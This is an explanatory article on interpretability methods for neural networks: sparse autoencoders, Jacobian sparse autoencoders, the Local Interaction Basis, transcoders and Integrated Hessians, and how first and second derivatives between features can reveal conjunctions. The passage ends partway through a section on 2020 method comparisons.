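# Sparse Jacobians and Hessians between features, and what they show about conjunctions

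## Features, derivatives and the AND function

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks carry out their computations. In much of this work, researchers first break a network's internal state into features, which are recognisable ingredients such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence contains a negation". They then try to work out how the network computes later features from earlier ones. Sparse Jacobians and feature Hessians are calculus tools for this second step. A Jacobian is a table of first derivatives, which measure how each later feature responds to a small change in each earlier one. A Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which can reveal that two earlier features act jointly. The simplest joint action is a conjunction, or AND, in which a later feature appears when two earlier features are both present but not when only one of them is.

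### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a list of numbers for each token. This list is the token's activation vector, and even a small model may use a thousand numbers for it. The model's layers update the vector one after another. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which processes each token position separately. The formula in *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark of how sparsely features interact in small language models, is the standard one for an MLP without its constant terms:

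MLP(x) = W₂·φ(W₁·x)

The matrix W₁ turns the activation vector x into the inputs of a set of neurons, the nonlinear function φ transforms each input separately, and W₂ combines the results into an output vector. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without φ, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, so the MLP would be linear and could add features but not compute an AND.

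Single neurons make poor features because many of them respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for directions in the activation vector instead. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model in which an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, and each weight is how strongly that feature is present. A network can hold more of these directions than the vector has dimensions, provided that few features are active at once. This is called superposition. For example, three feature directions can lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, then reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. If all three features are equally active, they cancel and the vector is zero, just as it would be if no feature were active.

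Nobody hands the researcher these directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a set of them, its dictionary, by rebuilding activation vectors from a few active features at a time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use this form:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec·z + b

The encoder matrix W_enc turns the activation x into a long list z of feature strengths. The columns of the decoder matrix W_dec are the feature directions, and the reconstruction x̂ is their sum, weighted by z. The constant vector b is an offset. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to make the squared distance between x and x̂ small. TopK enforces sparsity by keeping the k largest entries and setting the rest to zero. With k = 2, for example, the values 0.9, 0.1, 2.3 and 0.4 become 0.9, 0, 2.3 and 0. Earlier SAEs penalized large feature strengths instead, which had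 the side effect of shrinking all of them towards zero.

Gao and colleagues scaled the method to a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. Even at that size, the reconstruction lost a good deal of information. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

Researchers still use SAEs. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a suite of them trained for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, after other groups had done the same for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. For the smallest Qwen3 model in the suite, the dictionaries have roughly 16,000 or 65,000 features, with a target average of 80 or 160 active per token. The suite uses JumpReLU instead of TopK. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, so the number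 of active features can vary from token to token.

The researcher picks the size of the dictionary and the degree of sparsity, and the features depend on both choices. Shi and colleagues accordingly treat SAE directions as candidate estimates of a network's features. A dictionary can rebuild the activations well and still carve them up in a way that has little to do with how the network uses them. (Papers often call the entries of a dictionary "latents" for this reason; "feature" here means such an entry.)

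### What a list of active features leaves out

Suppose that an SAE on the vector entering an MLP finds two active features, one for rivers and one for banks, and that an SAE on the vector leaving it finds a feature for riverbanks. The MLP may have computed the AND of the two input features, but it may also have copied the river feature and ignored the other, added the two together, or relied on a third active feature that nobody examined. If rivers and banks appear together in every sentence of the sample, more counting on that sample can't distinguish these rules, because they differ only on inputs that the sample lacks.

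Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* that dictionary methods describe which features are present, but not how the network forms them or what effect they have afterwards. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) attribute this gap to how SAEs are trained. The objective of an ordinary SAE rewards a faithful reconstruction from few active features, but it doesn't reward having few connections between the features on one side of an MLP and those on the other.

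We still need a function from the input features to the output features. Farnik and colleagues build it by chaining three steps: decode the input features into an activation vector, run the MLP on that vector, and encode the result into output features. The same construction applies to any pair of dictionaries around any MLP. Interpreting the function is harder than building it. Shi and colleagues point out that one feature's influence on another through an MLP depends on the input. Because φ bends, the same increase in the river feature may change the riverbank feature on one token but not on the next.

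### Slopes, curvature and the joint effect

Two inputs and one output are enough to define the quantities in dispute. Let a and b be the strengths of two input features, each 0 when the feature is absent and 1 when it is present, and let the output feature be

f(a,b) = 2·ReLU(a + b − 1.5)

One neuron can compute AND as f(a, b) = 2 ReLU(a + b − 1.5). It adds the inputs, subtracts a threshold of 1.5 and sets any negative result to zero, and its output weight doubles what is left. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar neuron, ReLU(a + b − 1), for AND. Both give the same outputs at the four on/off combinations of the inputs, or corners, but the threshold of 1.5 keeps the bend away from the corners, so f has a definite slope at each of them. The function to compare with f is plain addition, a + b.

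| a | b | f(a,b) = 2·ReLU(a + b − 1.5) | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Joint effect | | 1 | 0 |

The joint effect in the last row is f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither). It measures how the effect of both inputs together differs from the sum of their separate effects. For the AND function it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for addition it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Any function of the form constant + p·a + q·b also gives zero, for any p and q. An OR, which outputs 1 when either or both inputs are present, has a joint effect of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A nonzero joint effect is therefore not enough to identify an AND, which requires the whole pattern of outputs 0, 0, 0, 1.

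In a real network, the joint effect of a and b can depend on the other active features. With this in mind, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) apply the same formula to whole language models in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt in their main experiments, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one layer, deleted random subsets of them from the activation, ran the rest of the model and recorded a score for some behaviour, such as preferring the correct verb form. If everything after that layer were linear up to a constant, a sum of individual feature effects would fit the scores perfectly. They tried 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, mostly on versions of Gemma, Mistral and Llama, and the additive fit was imperfect in every one, though often only slightly. So joint effects do occur outside toy functions. However, because the score is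 measured at the end of the network, the error in the fit combines the effects of all later layers and can't be used to locate a joint effect in a particular MLP.

The Jacobian measures the effect of small changes to the inputs, while the joint effect measures the effect of switching them on and off. Its entry for output feature i and input feature j is the derivative of the first with respect to the second. If the entry is 0.5, raising the input by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.005. The function f has a single output, so its Jacobian is a row of two slopes, both 0 where a + b is below 1.5 and both 2 where it is above. Real Jacobians are much larger. With 32,000 features on each side of an MLP, the Jacobian has about a billion entries for every token. If TopK leaves 32 features active on each side, only 32 × 32 = 1,024 of those entries relate two active features. A Jacobian is usefully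 sparse when most of these 1,024 entries are also close to zero.

Differentiating again gives a Hessian for each output, with one row and one column per input. Each diagonal entry is the rate at which the slope with respect to an input changes as that input grows. Each off-diagonal entry is a mixed derivative, ∂²f/∂a∂b, the rate at which the slope with respect to a changes as b grows. For a + b, the mixed derivative is zero because the slope with respect to a is always 1. For the product a·b, that slope is b, so the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere. With 32 active inputs and 32 active outputs, there are 496 input pairs per output and 15,872 mixed derivatives to inspect per token, many more than the number of slopes.

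For a smooth function, adding up the mixed derivative over the square between (0,0) and (1,1) gives exactly the joint effect. You can think of the mixed derivative as the joint effect of two very small nudges, divided by the product of their sizes.

The product a·b has the same outputs as f at the corners (0, 0, 0 and 1), and therefore the same joint effect, but its second derivatives are different. The mixed derivative of the product is 1 everywhere, while that of f is 0 everywhere except on the line a + b = 1.5, where the slopes jump and no ordinary second derivative exists. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, note that ReLU networks in general have this property because they consist of flat pieces joined at bends, so a second-derivative method has to smooth the bends before it can detect anything. Whether derivatives detect a conjunction therefore depends on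 how the network computes it, as well as on whether it is present.

### Binding, and four views of conjunctions

A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the features red, blue, square and circle, and so does a picture of a blue square and a red circle. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) uses "the binding problem" to mean the problem of knowing which of these features belong to the same object.

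Researchers have studied conjunctions in four ways. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, and later Farnik and colleagues, look for features with sparse first derivatives between them, so that only a few earlier features could contribute to each later one. Janizek and colleagues use second derivatives and treat a large mixed derivative, accumulated between a reference input and the actual one, as the sign that two inputs act jointly. Pearce and colleagues replace the usual MLP with one whose outputs are explicit sums of products, which lets them read the interacting pairs off the weights. Hänni and colleagues, and Newgas (2025) in *Compressed Computation*, study networks in which many ANDs share the same neurons, so that no single neuron computes any one of them by itself.

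These views differ on three questions. The first is whether the map between features is so nearly linear that first derivatives describe it well, which would leave few conjunctions to find. The second is whether the measured sparsity is a property of the network or a result of the dictionary and metric that researchers used. The third is whether a feature for "red and square" binds both properties to the same object or only indicates that the scene contains something red and something square.

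## The case for sparse first derivatives

Farnik and colleagues argue for sparse first derivatives with a comparison from programming. A Python function with five arguments is usually understandable, but one with 32,000 is nearly impossible to reason about, even if every argument has a clear name. Likewise, if the dictionary on the input side of an MLP has 32,000 features, nobody can state the rule for an output feature unless most of those features have no effect on it.

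TopK leaves only 32 input features active on a token, but a different 32 are active on the next token, and a rule for the output feature has to cover them all. Even 32 inputs would be a lot. Five on/off inputs have 32 combinations, which fit in a small table, while 32 inputs have more than four billion.

Sparse connections would also shrink the search for conjunctions. If only five of the 32 active inputs have slopes worth considering, each output feature has only ten pairs of inputs to check instead of 496. The slopes don't show which of the ten pairs, if any, acts as an AND, but a person can check them all.

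Farnik and colleagues also require the method to work without a task chosen in advance. Earlier methods for finding circuits (small parts of a network that do a recognisable task) start from a task, defined by a set of prompts and a measure of success, and look for the connections that matter for it. Nobody can list every task a language model does, so a general account of its computations has to come from ordinary text.

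### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq and colleagues, mainly at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to get sparse connections without a learned dictionary. They assumed that a network has no more features than its activation vector has dimensions. This rules out superposition, so finding the features only requires a better set of coordinates for each layer. They knew of the evidence for superposition from SAEs, but considered superposition the more complicated hypothesis and wanted to test the simpler one. They compute their coordinates, called the Local Interaction Basis (LIB), in two steps.

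The first step uses principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Bushnaq and colleagues subtract the average activation, rotate the vector so that its coordinates follow the principal components, and drop the directions with almost no variation. They then rescale the remaining directions so that each has a variance of 1, which is called whitening. Every direction then has the same variance, so in the second step they can choose directions by their effects alone.

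The second step uses the Jacobian from the current layer to the features of the next one. Bushnaq and colleagues compute this Jacobian on every data point, stack the results into one tall matrix, and take its right singular vectors. These vectors are perpendicular directions in the current layer, ordered by how strongly movement along them changes the next layer. The researchers then drop the directions that have almost no effect and scale the others by their effect.

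This can make connections sparser. For example, suppose a and b are two whitened inputs, and the next layer computes 2(a + b) and a − b. Each output depends on both inputs, so there are four connections. The singular vectors point along u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2. In these coordinates the outputs are 2√2·u and √2·v, so there are only two connections, and u gets twice the weight of v because it has twice the effect.

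The whole transformation of an activation x is a product of matrices:

x_LIB = Λ^½ · V · D^−½ · U · H · x

The factors apply from right to left. H subtracts the average, U rotates to the principal components, and D^−½ rescales them. V then rotates to the singular vectors, and Λ^½ multiplies by the singular values. Each layer's coordinates depend on those of the next, so the calculation starts at the end of the network and works backwards.

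The example is easier than a real network in that its Jacobian is the same for every input. A real layer's Jacobian changes from one data point to the next, and no single rotation suits all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their stacked version as a guess at the best compromise, and they have no proof that it gives the sparsest connections.

They measure a connection with integrated gradients, multiplying the input feature's value by its average slope on the straight line from zero to the observed activation. They then remove the weakest connections one by one and record how many the network needs to keep its performance. The baseline is the principal components alone.

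Their first test was a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, trained five times from different random starting points. In the middle layer, about 14 principal components had no apparent use across the five networks, compared with 3 LIB directions. LIB needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three. Its features were no more likely than the principal components to track a single frequency, the natural unit of the algorithm that such networks learn.

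The results were better on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks had two hidden layers of 60 neurons, and LIB needed fewer connections than the baseline at every layer in every training run. In the most closely examined network, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

LIB also isolated a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, a distinction that was spread over several principal components. Used alone, this direction ranked a random animal picture and a random vehicle picture in the right order 93.2% of the time, against 94.6% for the network's full output. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the value along this direction to what is typical for the correct category, accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is good evidence that the network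 uses the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles.

The method failed on language models. In GPT2-small, removing 80 to 95% of the connections raised prediction loss by less than 0.1, but the same was true of the principal components, and LIB's advantage was small and noisy. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a rise of 0.1 is not negligible. With 768 directions on each side of a layer, removing even 95% would leave nearly 30,000 connections. The first four LIB directions tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the others had no clear meaning. On Tinystories-1M, a much smaller model trained on simple stories, LIB was consistently sparser than the baseline across attention and MLP layers, but the connections were still fairly dense and the features no easier to interpret.

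Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models have more features than dimensions, contrary to their starting assumption. If so, no choice of perpendicular coordinates can separate the features, however well it accounts for the Jacobian.

Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, combine similar techniques with a large dictionary. They average the Jacobian from one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B to the last layer, keep the 1,536 most influential of 2,304 directions, and train an SAE on what is left. The SAE also learns its own whitening step. In tests of how well a few coordinates predict a text's label, the reduced activations did better than the full ones. With an SAE, however, the reduction helped slightly when the test allowed very few features and apparently not at all when it allowed more. These tests measure what individual features detect, so they don't show whether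 the features on two layers connect sparsely.

### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik and colleagues also keep the large dictionary, but they include the sparsity of the connections in its training objective. Their Jacobian sparse autoencoder (JSAE) consists of two SAEs trained together, one on the vector x that enters an MLP and one on the vector y that leaves it.

The link between them is the function from input features to output features. Farnik and colleagues write it as

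f_s = e_y ∘ f ∘ d_x ∘ τ_k

where the small circles mean "applied after". The decoder (d_x), the MLP (f) and the encoder (e_y) form the same chain as before, with a TopK step (τ_k) in front. The training loss has three parts:

L = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) · Σ|J_ij|

The first two loss terms are the mean squared reconstruction errors of the two SAEs. The third is an L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the entries of J, the Jacobian of f_s. The researcher sets the penalty's weight λ, and λ = 0 gives two ordinary SAEs.

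The L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the slopes, so it adds nothing extra for concentrating an effect in one connection. Slopes of 1 and 0 get the same penalty as slopes of 0.5 and 0.5, because both pairs add up to 1. If the penalty summed squares instead, it would be 1 for the first pair and only 0.5 for the second, so training would tend to spread an effect over many connections.

At first, Farnik and colleagues fed the MLP the input SAE's reconstruction x̂ and trained the second SAE on the MLP's output. Training was unstable because every change to the first SAE changed the second one's training data, which were meaningless early in training. They now feed the MLP the original x, so both SAEs learn from activations that the model produces.

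The main obstacle was the size of the Jacobian. With 32,000 features on each side, it has about a billion slopes per token, or a trillion for a training batch of 1,000 tokens. At four bytes per number, that is about four terabytes for a single training step.

TopK removes nearly all of this. The τ_k at the start of f_s leaves the input features unchanged, because at most k of them are nonzero, but it changes the derivatives. An inactive feature raised slightly above zero still misses the top k, so τ_k sets it back to zero and its slope is exactly zero. Without τ_k, that small increase could alter the output, and the Jacobian would need an entry for it. The TopK at the end of the encoder e_y does the same for inactive output features. For k = 32, that leaves 1,024 slopes per token, and the batch needs about four megabytes.

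Farnik and colleagues also avoid automatic differentiation, the usual software for computing derivatives, which would need k separate passes per token. For an MLP of the form W₂·φ(W₁·x), the chain rule gives the small table directly:

J = (W_enc · W₂) · diag(φ′(z)) · (W₁ · W_dec)

Here W_enc contains only the encoder rows of the active output features, and W_dec only the decoder columns of the active input features. The vector z holds the inputs to the MLP's neurons, and φ′ is the slope of the activation function. If the MLP has 4,000 neurons, the three factors are 32 × 4,000, 4,000 × 4,000 and 4,000 × 32 matrices. The middle one is diagonal, so 4,000 numbers are enough to specify it.

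The derivative of an output feature with respect to an input feature is a sum over neurons. Each neuron contributes the product of the input feature's effect on the neuron, the neuron's current slope, and the neuron's effect on the output feature. Once the active features are known, everything except the slopes is a fixed weight.

For the single AND neuron 2·ReLU(a + b − 1.5), the formula gives slopes of 2 and 2 when both inputs are present. Plain addition, a + b, gives 1 and 1. In each case the two connections are equally strong, so the Jacobian shows which inputs contribute but not how they combine. The two functions differ on a token with only one of the inputs, but the AND output is inactive there and drops out of the 32 × 32 table. Recognising the AND therefore requires comparing tokens or going beyond first derivatives.

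Also, a near-zero slope guarantees only that a small change has little effect. Farnik and colleagues answer that the map between features is close to linear, in which case the slope also predicts the effect of a large change.

### Cost, quality and interpretability

The experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Farnik and colleagues trained each pair of SAEs on 300 million tokens of text with k = 32. For the largest model, each dictionary had 64 features per dimension, or about 65,000 in total.

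They measured training time in a shorter run of 100 million tokens on Pythia-70m. A pair of JSAEs took 72 minutes and a single ordinary SAE took 33. Two ordinary SAEs would take 66 minutes, so the Jacobian penalty seems to add little. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) cites this work to show that a sparsity penalty on a Jacobian is practical for large models, at about twice the training time of a penalty on the features alone. That overstates the time the penalty adds, because the doubling comes mostly from training two SAEs instead of one. However, the timings come from a very small model.

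The amount of sparsity gained depends on λ. Training doesn't push the slope between two active features to exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues count how many of the 1,024 slopes exceed a small threshold such as 0.01. With a small λ, the two SAEs behave like ordinary ones. With λ well above 1, reconstructions get worse, and the language model predicts text less well when these reconstructions replace its activations. In a range between these values, far fewer slopes exceed the threshold and predictions get only slightly worse. Farnik and colleagues chose λ = 0.5 for Pythia-410m and about 1 for the smaller models.

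Almost all the damage from a high λ is to the output SAE, and the paper doesn't explain why. With the same settings at every layer, quality was lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones, so each layer may need its own λ.

Sparse connections between features would be of little use if the features themselves were no longer interpretable. Farnik and colleagues checked interpretability with an automatic test called fuzzing. One language model writes a description of a feature from texts in which it is active. Another is given texts with some tokens highlighted and predicts, from the description alone, whether the feature is active on those tokens. JSAE features scored about as well as ordinary SAE features on the layers tested in Pythia-70m and Pythia-410m. A forum post that accompanied the paper, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, adds that JSAE features may do slightly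 better, though the difference may not be statistically significant.

These scores show little more than that the penalty did no obvious harm. Farnik and colleagues note that ordinary SAEs trained on a network with random weights score about as well as those trained on a real language model. A feature can therefore score well without being part of any learned computation.

The connections themselves are harder to judge. Farnik and colleagues examined some of the pairs with the largest average slopes. In one pair from layer 15 of Pythia-410m, both features are active on the token just before "'t" in words like "didn't" and "couldn't". The slope is about 0.39, the input feature's strength peaks at around 20, and the output feature's peaks at 6 to 7. Multiplying the slope by the peak input strength gives roughly 8, so the input feature alone could account for the whole output. This looks like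 copying, with no sign of a conjunction.

In another of the strongest pairs, by contrast, the slope is about 0.33 and the output feature peaks near 5, but the input feature never exceeds 2.4 in the leading examples. The input can therefore contribute at most about 0.8, and the rest must come from other features or constant terms. A large slope means that the output is sensitive to an input, but that input may not supply most of the output.

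Most connections are also rare, so there are only a handful of examples for interpreting a typical one. Across 10,000 documents, the median pair of features was active together on only 3 tokens in Pythia-70m, 2 in Pythia-160m and 6 in Pythia-410m. The averages were much higher, between 63 and 179, because a few pairs are very common.

Farnik and colleagues also found that a slope correlates only weakly with the strengths of the two features it connects, contrary to their hopes. Most of the correlations were about 0.1 in a sample of 10,000 tokens from Pythia-70m. Feature strengths are thus a poor guide to slopes, which supports the original complaint that a list of active features leaves out the computation. The researchers found the feature pairs generally interpretable, but they consider proper interpretation subtle and leave it to future work.

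### How transcoders differ

A transcoder decomposes an MLP in a different way, by training a much wider MLP to give the same outputs from the same inputs while using only a few of its hidden units at a time. Each hidden unit then serves as a feature. The transcoder's inputs and outputs are still ordinary, dense activation vectors.

Farnik and colleagues think the two methods address different questions. An active transcoder feature shows that the MLP is doing some computation related to, say, negation. A JSAE shows which few input features produced the negation feature in the output. The JSAE also leaves the MLP in place, while the transcoder replaces it with a copy that may work differently inside. Farnik and colleagues conclude that no meaningful numerical comparison of the two is possible yet.

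We can check a transcoder against the MLP it copies by comparing their Jacobians, because a faithful transcoder should match the MLP's slopes as well as its outputs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) computes both Jacobians at the same token and measures how similar they are. Each active feature in the transcoder reads one direction e and writes one direction d, so the transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of the products d·eᵀ over the active features.

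In many layers, fewer than ten neurons or features aligned with a normalization weight dominate the similarity score, so the paper rescales the tables to keep them from determining the result. The score also measures only fidelity. A transcoder could match every slope of the MLP and still have features that each depend on thousands of earlier ones.

### Gated MLPs, whole blocks and fixed connections

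The original JSAE method covers only one MLP at a time, and only older, GPT-2-style MLPs. It doesn't cover attention, so it can't trace how information moves between tokens. It also relies on TopK to keep the table small. Farnik and colleagues left all of these problems for later work and expected the extension to newer MLPs to be fairly easy.

Most recent language models use gated MLPs, which multiply two quantities computed from the same input:

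MLP(x) = W_down · (σ(W_g·x) ⊙ (W_u·x))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and σ(W_g·x) is the gate, which controls how much of W_u·x gets through. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives the Jacobian for Gemma's version:

J = W_down · [diag(s₁)·W_g + diag(s₂)·W_u]

with s₁ = σ′(W_g·x) ⊙ (W_u·x) and s₂ = σ(W_g·x). This is the product rule from calculus. The first term covers changes to the gate and the second covers changes to what passes through it. Multiplying by the active encoder rows on the left and the active decoder columns on the right would give a 32 × 32 table of feature slopes, just as for the older MLPs. The arithmetic is therefore as easy as Farnik and colleagues expected.

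It is less clear whether the penalty would find equally sparse connections in gated MLPs. Because s₁ contains W_u·x, the slope through the gate grows with the quantity that the gate controls. Two features can therefore act jointly at any strength, not only near a bend in the activation function. The experiments on Pythia don't test this case, since Pythia's MLPs have no gate.

*SCALAR* extends the formula in another direction, to the whole feedforward block. In a transformer, the MLP's output is added to the vector that entered the block (the skip connection), and a normalization step comes before the MLP. For a normalization h that treats each coordinate separately, the table becomes

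J = W_enc · (I + W₂ · diag(φ′) · W₁ · diag(h′)) · W_dec

The identity matrix I comes from the skip connection. It contributes a slope for every feature that passes through unchanged, whatever the MLP does.

The usual normalization, LayerNorm, doesn't fit this formula because each of its outputs depends on all of its inputs. Storing LayerNorm's Jacobian for a sequence of 1,024 tokens in GPT-2 small would take about 600 million entries. *SCALAR* replaces LayerNorm with DynamicTanh, which acts on each coordinate separately, and fine-tunes the model to work with it. This may be more drastic than necessary, because LayerNorm's Jacobian is a diagonal matrix plus two very simple corrections, so a program can multiply by it without storing every entry.

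Attention is a harder case because every token can influence every later one. *SCALAR* puts the full Jacobian for the same model and sequence length at 2.25 terabytes. For complete transformer blocks, which include attention, it trains only SAEs without a Jacobian penalty.

A forum post on *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* has the same aim but drops the Jacobian penalty. It also gives its own version of the programming argument, comparing ten inputs with ten thousand. The method trains transcoders whose features can contribute to several later layers, together with SAEs on attention outputs. Each possible connection between an earlier and a later feature has a learned on/off switch, and a training penalty turns most of the switches off.

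The switches are the same for every token, so the same connections are available throughout the data. A JSAE is sparse token by token, so an output feature could depend on five inputs in one sentence, five others in the next, and hundreds in total. The switches also make unused connections exactly zero, so the researcher doesn't need to choose a threshold. The method still takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it doesn't explain why one token attends to another.

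The results, on Pythia-70m, are preliminary. Reconstruction improved with more connections but remained poor, and many features never became active. The post's author looked closely at a version with a median of about 100 connections per feature. Many of the features and connections made sense, but the author doubts that they give much more insight than the largest weights between ordinary SAE features would, and expects a clear benefit only below about 20 connections per feature.

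The same experiments showed a problem with counting a feature's inputs to judge how hard it is to understand. Dictionaries often split a broad feature into many narrow ones, so a later feature that responds to animals may need separate connections to "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and hundreds more instead of one to "animal". By the programming argument this feature is hopeless to understand, even though its rule can be stated in one short sentence. The post suggests using dictionaries that learn broad and narrow features together, or grouping similar features by hand afterwards, as researchers at Anthropic have done.

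## The case for second derivatives

A sparse Jacobian narrows down the inputs that matter to an output feature, but it has only one entry per input for that feature. In an AND of a and b, neither input has any effect while the other is absent, so no score for a alone can describe the rule. Some researchers therefore use second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one input changes with the other.

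*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts bike rentals from the weather. If the effect of wind depends on the temperature, separate scores for wind and temperature don't show that the model combines the two. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) argues that some tasks require interactions. For example, a model that judges film reviews has to combine "not" with the word it negates, and if no such interaction is detectable, the model needs fixing.

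Most of this work scores a network's raw inputs, such as words, rather than dictionary features. But the formulas apply to any function, including the one that maps the features before an MLP to the features after it.

### Applying integrated gradients to itself

Integrated gradients, which Bushnaq and colleagues used to measure connections, multiplies the change in a feature by its average slope. Between a baseline x′ and an actual input x, feature i gets this share of the change in the output:

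φ_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point in the brackets moves along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The shares of all features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Janizek and colleagues noticed that φ_i is itself a function of x, so integrated gradients can be applied to it too. The result, Γ_ij, is feature j's contribution to φ_i. They call this method Integrated Hessians.

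The derivation takes two steps. First, differentiate φ_i with respect to a different feature, x_j. The derivative moves inside the integral, and the chain rule adds a factor of α because x_j is multiplied by α there:

∂φ_i/∂x_j = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ α · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Second, average this slope along the line from the baseline to the input again, with β as the position on the line. This replaces x − x′ by β(x − x′) throughout, and multiplying by the change in x_j gives

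Γ_ij(x) = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

For i = j there is an additional term, (x_i − x′_i) times the average of the first derivative ∂f/∂x_i over the same points. It arises because x_i also appears in the factor in front of the first integral.

Completeness makes each row of this table add up to the ordinary share φ_i, and the whole table add up to f(x) − f(x′). Janizek and colleagues call the second property interaction completeness. They argue that without it, it would be unclear how to interpret the size of an interaction. They treat the diagonal entry Γ_ii as the main effect of feature i, which is its share φ_i minus its interactions with all other features.

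The first example is XOR (exclusive or), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is present. The polynomial a + b − 2ab has this pattern. On the line from (0,0) to (1,1), its slope with respect to each input falls steadily from 1 to −1, so the average is zero. Integrated gradients therefore assigns zero to both inputs at (1,1), just as it does at (0,0), where neither is present. Integrated Hessians distinguishes the two cases. At (1,1) each diagonal entry is ½ and each off-diagonal entry is −½, because each input alone would raise the output but the combination cancels the rise.

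Janizek and colleagues found the same contrast in a neural network that computes XOR. The network is flat around all four input combinations, so its ordinary Hessian is zero at each one. The curvature lies between these points, and only a method that samples points along the path from the baseline to the input can detect it.

The language example for Integrated Hessians is the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small pre-trained transformer, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler network without pre-training rated it negative with 97.6% confidence, and its main interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". These interactions help explain why only DistilBERT got the sentence right.

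But a positive interaction isn't always a conjunction. The negative adjectives in "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" also interact positively with each other in DistilBERT. One is enough to make the review negative, and the others add almost nothing. If one or more bad words lower a score from 0 to −1, the joint effect of two bad words is −1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 1. This is an OR in the negative direction, but it has the same joint effect as an AND in the positive direction.

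### ReLU networks and smoothing

Integrated Hessians would give every pair of features a score of zero if applied directly to a ReLU network, because the network consists of linear pieces joined at bends.

Janizek and colleagues get around this by replacing each ReLU in the trained network with a smooth function, SoftPlus:

SoftPlus_β(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz))

The second derivative of SoftPlus is a bump around z = 0 with height β/4 and area 1. A larger β makes the bump taller and narrower and brings SoftPlus closer to ReLU. Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus changes the network's outputs and first-order attributions very little, so the network needs no retraining.

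A smaller β smooths the network more, which reduces the computation needed for the integrals but moves the smoothed network further from the original. A computer can evaluate the integrals at only a limited number of points, which may miss a very narrow bump. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues prove a bound on the number of points needed that grows with β². They also needed fewer points when β was smaller in randomly initialised networks with five and ten hidden layers.

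*SmoothHess* (2023) smooths the network as a whole instead of its individual neurons. It averages the network's output over points drawn from a Gaussian distribution around x, then takes the Hessian of this average. An extension of Stein's lemma lets it estimate this Hessian using only first derivatives of the original network.

The width of the Gaussian now has the role of β, and it can determine the result. For the AND neuron 2·ReLU(a + b − 1.5) at (1,1), the smoothed mixed derivative is about 0.83 when the standard deviation for each input is 0.25. It is about 0.01 when the standard deviation is 0.1, because hardly any of the random points reach the ReLU's bend.

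Many language models don't have this problem. DistilBERT and Pythia use GELU, an activation function that curves smoothly, so their second derivatives exist without any replacement.

### The tests of 2020

Janizek and colleagues used simulated data to compare their method, Integrated Hessians, with those available in 2020. To compare speed, they computed all pairwise interactions for 1,000 inputs to a five-layer network. Integrated Hessians was slower than the older methods with few features, but with 500 it was faster than all of them except the ordinary Hessian. The Shapley interaction index, an established alternative from game theory, would have taken about 1,000 hours even when approximated with only 200 random samples.

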